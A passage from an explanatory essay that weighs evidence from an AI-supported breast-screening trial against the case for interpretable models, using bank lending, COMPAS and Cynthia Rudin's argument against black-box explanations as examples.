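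A Swedish trial of breast screening is good evidence for the director. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10 and only one read the rest, as described in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) discusses them alongside the trial's earlier reports.

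| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44 per cent. The difference in how many cancers were diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. But the researchers ruled out an increase of 20 per cent, as they had set out to do.

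The first row needs careful interpretation. Adding the second and third rows gives about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. Random assignment should have made the groups equally ill, so the control group probably had about 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 that had not yet been found. Some of those women would have benefited from an earlier diagnosis. Others may have had tumours that would never have caused them problems, and finding such tumours with AI would have led to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

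The researchers could establish all this without explaining any of the scores. For a hospital deciding whether to adopt the software, the trial is far better evidence than any explanation would be.

The study cannot show which women fared worse because of the AI. About 80 women in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings. Two radiologists working without AI might have detected some of these cancers earlier, but no woman was screened both ways. If the AI had prevented an early diagnosis for all 80 and enabled one for about 90 other women, the totals would look much the same as if it had harmed nobody.

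An account of how the network arrived at a score would not identify these women either. The hospital's records would help more, because they would show each woman's score. Two people read a scan that scored 10, as they would have without AI, but only one read a scan that scored lower. In Norwegian screening data, the version used in the trial gave a score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected. The Swedish rule would have assigned the other 12.9 per cent to a single reader, who might still have found them. To investigate one woman's case, the hospital could mix her old scan with others and ask two radiologists to read them all without AI. The result would not be conclusive, since readers vary, but it would address her question directly.

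Good results also have to come from tests of people using the system, not of the model alone. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. Sánchez also cites smaller studies in which incorrect AI advice misled doctors, even some with training in how AI works. GPT-4 is an old model, but a newer one would need its own test with doctors.

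The director's argument is weaker for lending. A woman at a screening clinic and her radiologist both want to find any cancer, while Ana and the bank disagree about whether she should have the loan. The bank might reduce its bad debts by refusing some people who would have repaid. It could estimate how many by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept some losses. Even good average results would not resolve the complaint of an applicant who suspects that the bank refused her because of her ethnic origin, or who has found an error in her file.

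### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, an American computer scientist, rejects the choice between unexplained results and unreliable explanations. In her 2019 paper, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models*, she argued that a simplified explanation must differ from the model somewhere, because an explanation that matched it completely would be the model itself. If the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, an applicant can't tell whether her case is among the other 10 per cent.

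Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate. When the data come in tables with meaningful columns, many models often predict almost equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. Her example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A few rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. She suggested that firms should not be allowed to use a black box for certain important decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would make them report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

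Rebera and colleagues report that researchers generally see a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, and they quote a 2023 review's claim that transparent models "cannot handle sophisticated real-world applications". But a more recent comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), supports Rudin, at least for tabular data. Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of readable additive model, which sum a separate curve for each input, against seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off. The two sides are partly talking about different data, since nobody has a short formula that reads mammograms as well as a neural network does.

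Rudin's case for readable models is strong for Ana's bank because a loan application is a table of data. With such a model, the bank could show Ana how each fact about her changed the estimate, and she could redo the calculation. Bordt and colleagues argue that neither post-hoc explanations nor regulation can fully align a firm's interests with the public's, so anyone unwilling to leave the firm any discretion has to forbid black boxes. But they warn that excluding black boxes from areas such as healthcare could hold back useful products.

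Making a model readable doesn't solve every problem. The bank could keep a simple formula secret, and a readable version of the American health-risk algorithm would still have had the wrong target. A readable model could also harm people if it were slightly less accurate. If it got one more application in 200 wrong, a bank with 10,000 applicants a year would make 50 more mistakes, and some of those would be refusals of people who would have repaid.

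The milder version of Rudin's proposal fits lending well, because it would make the bank show what it gains from using a model that nobody can read. If the gain is negligible, the bank has no good reason to deny its applicants a readable model. For breast screening, the same comparison would probably favour the neural network. A woman could do little with a readable formula for her mammogram, and she would strongly object if it missed more cancers.
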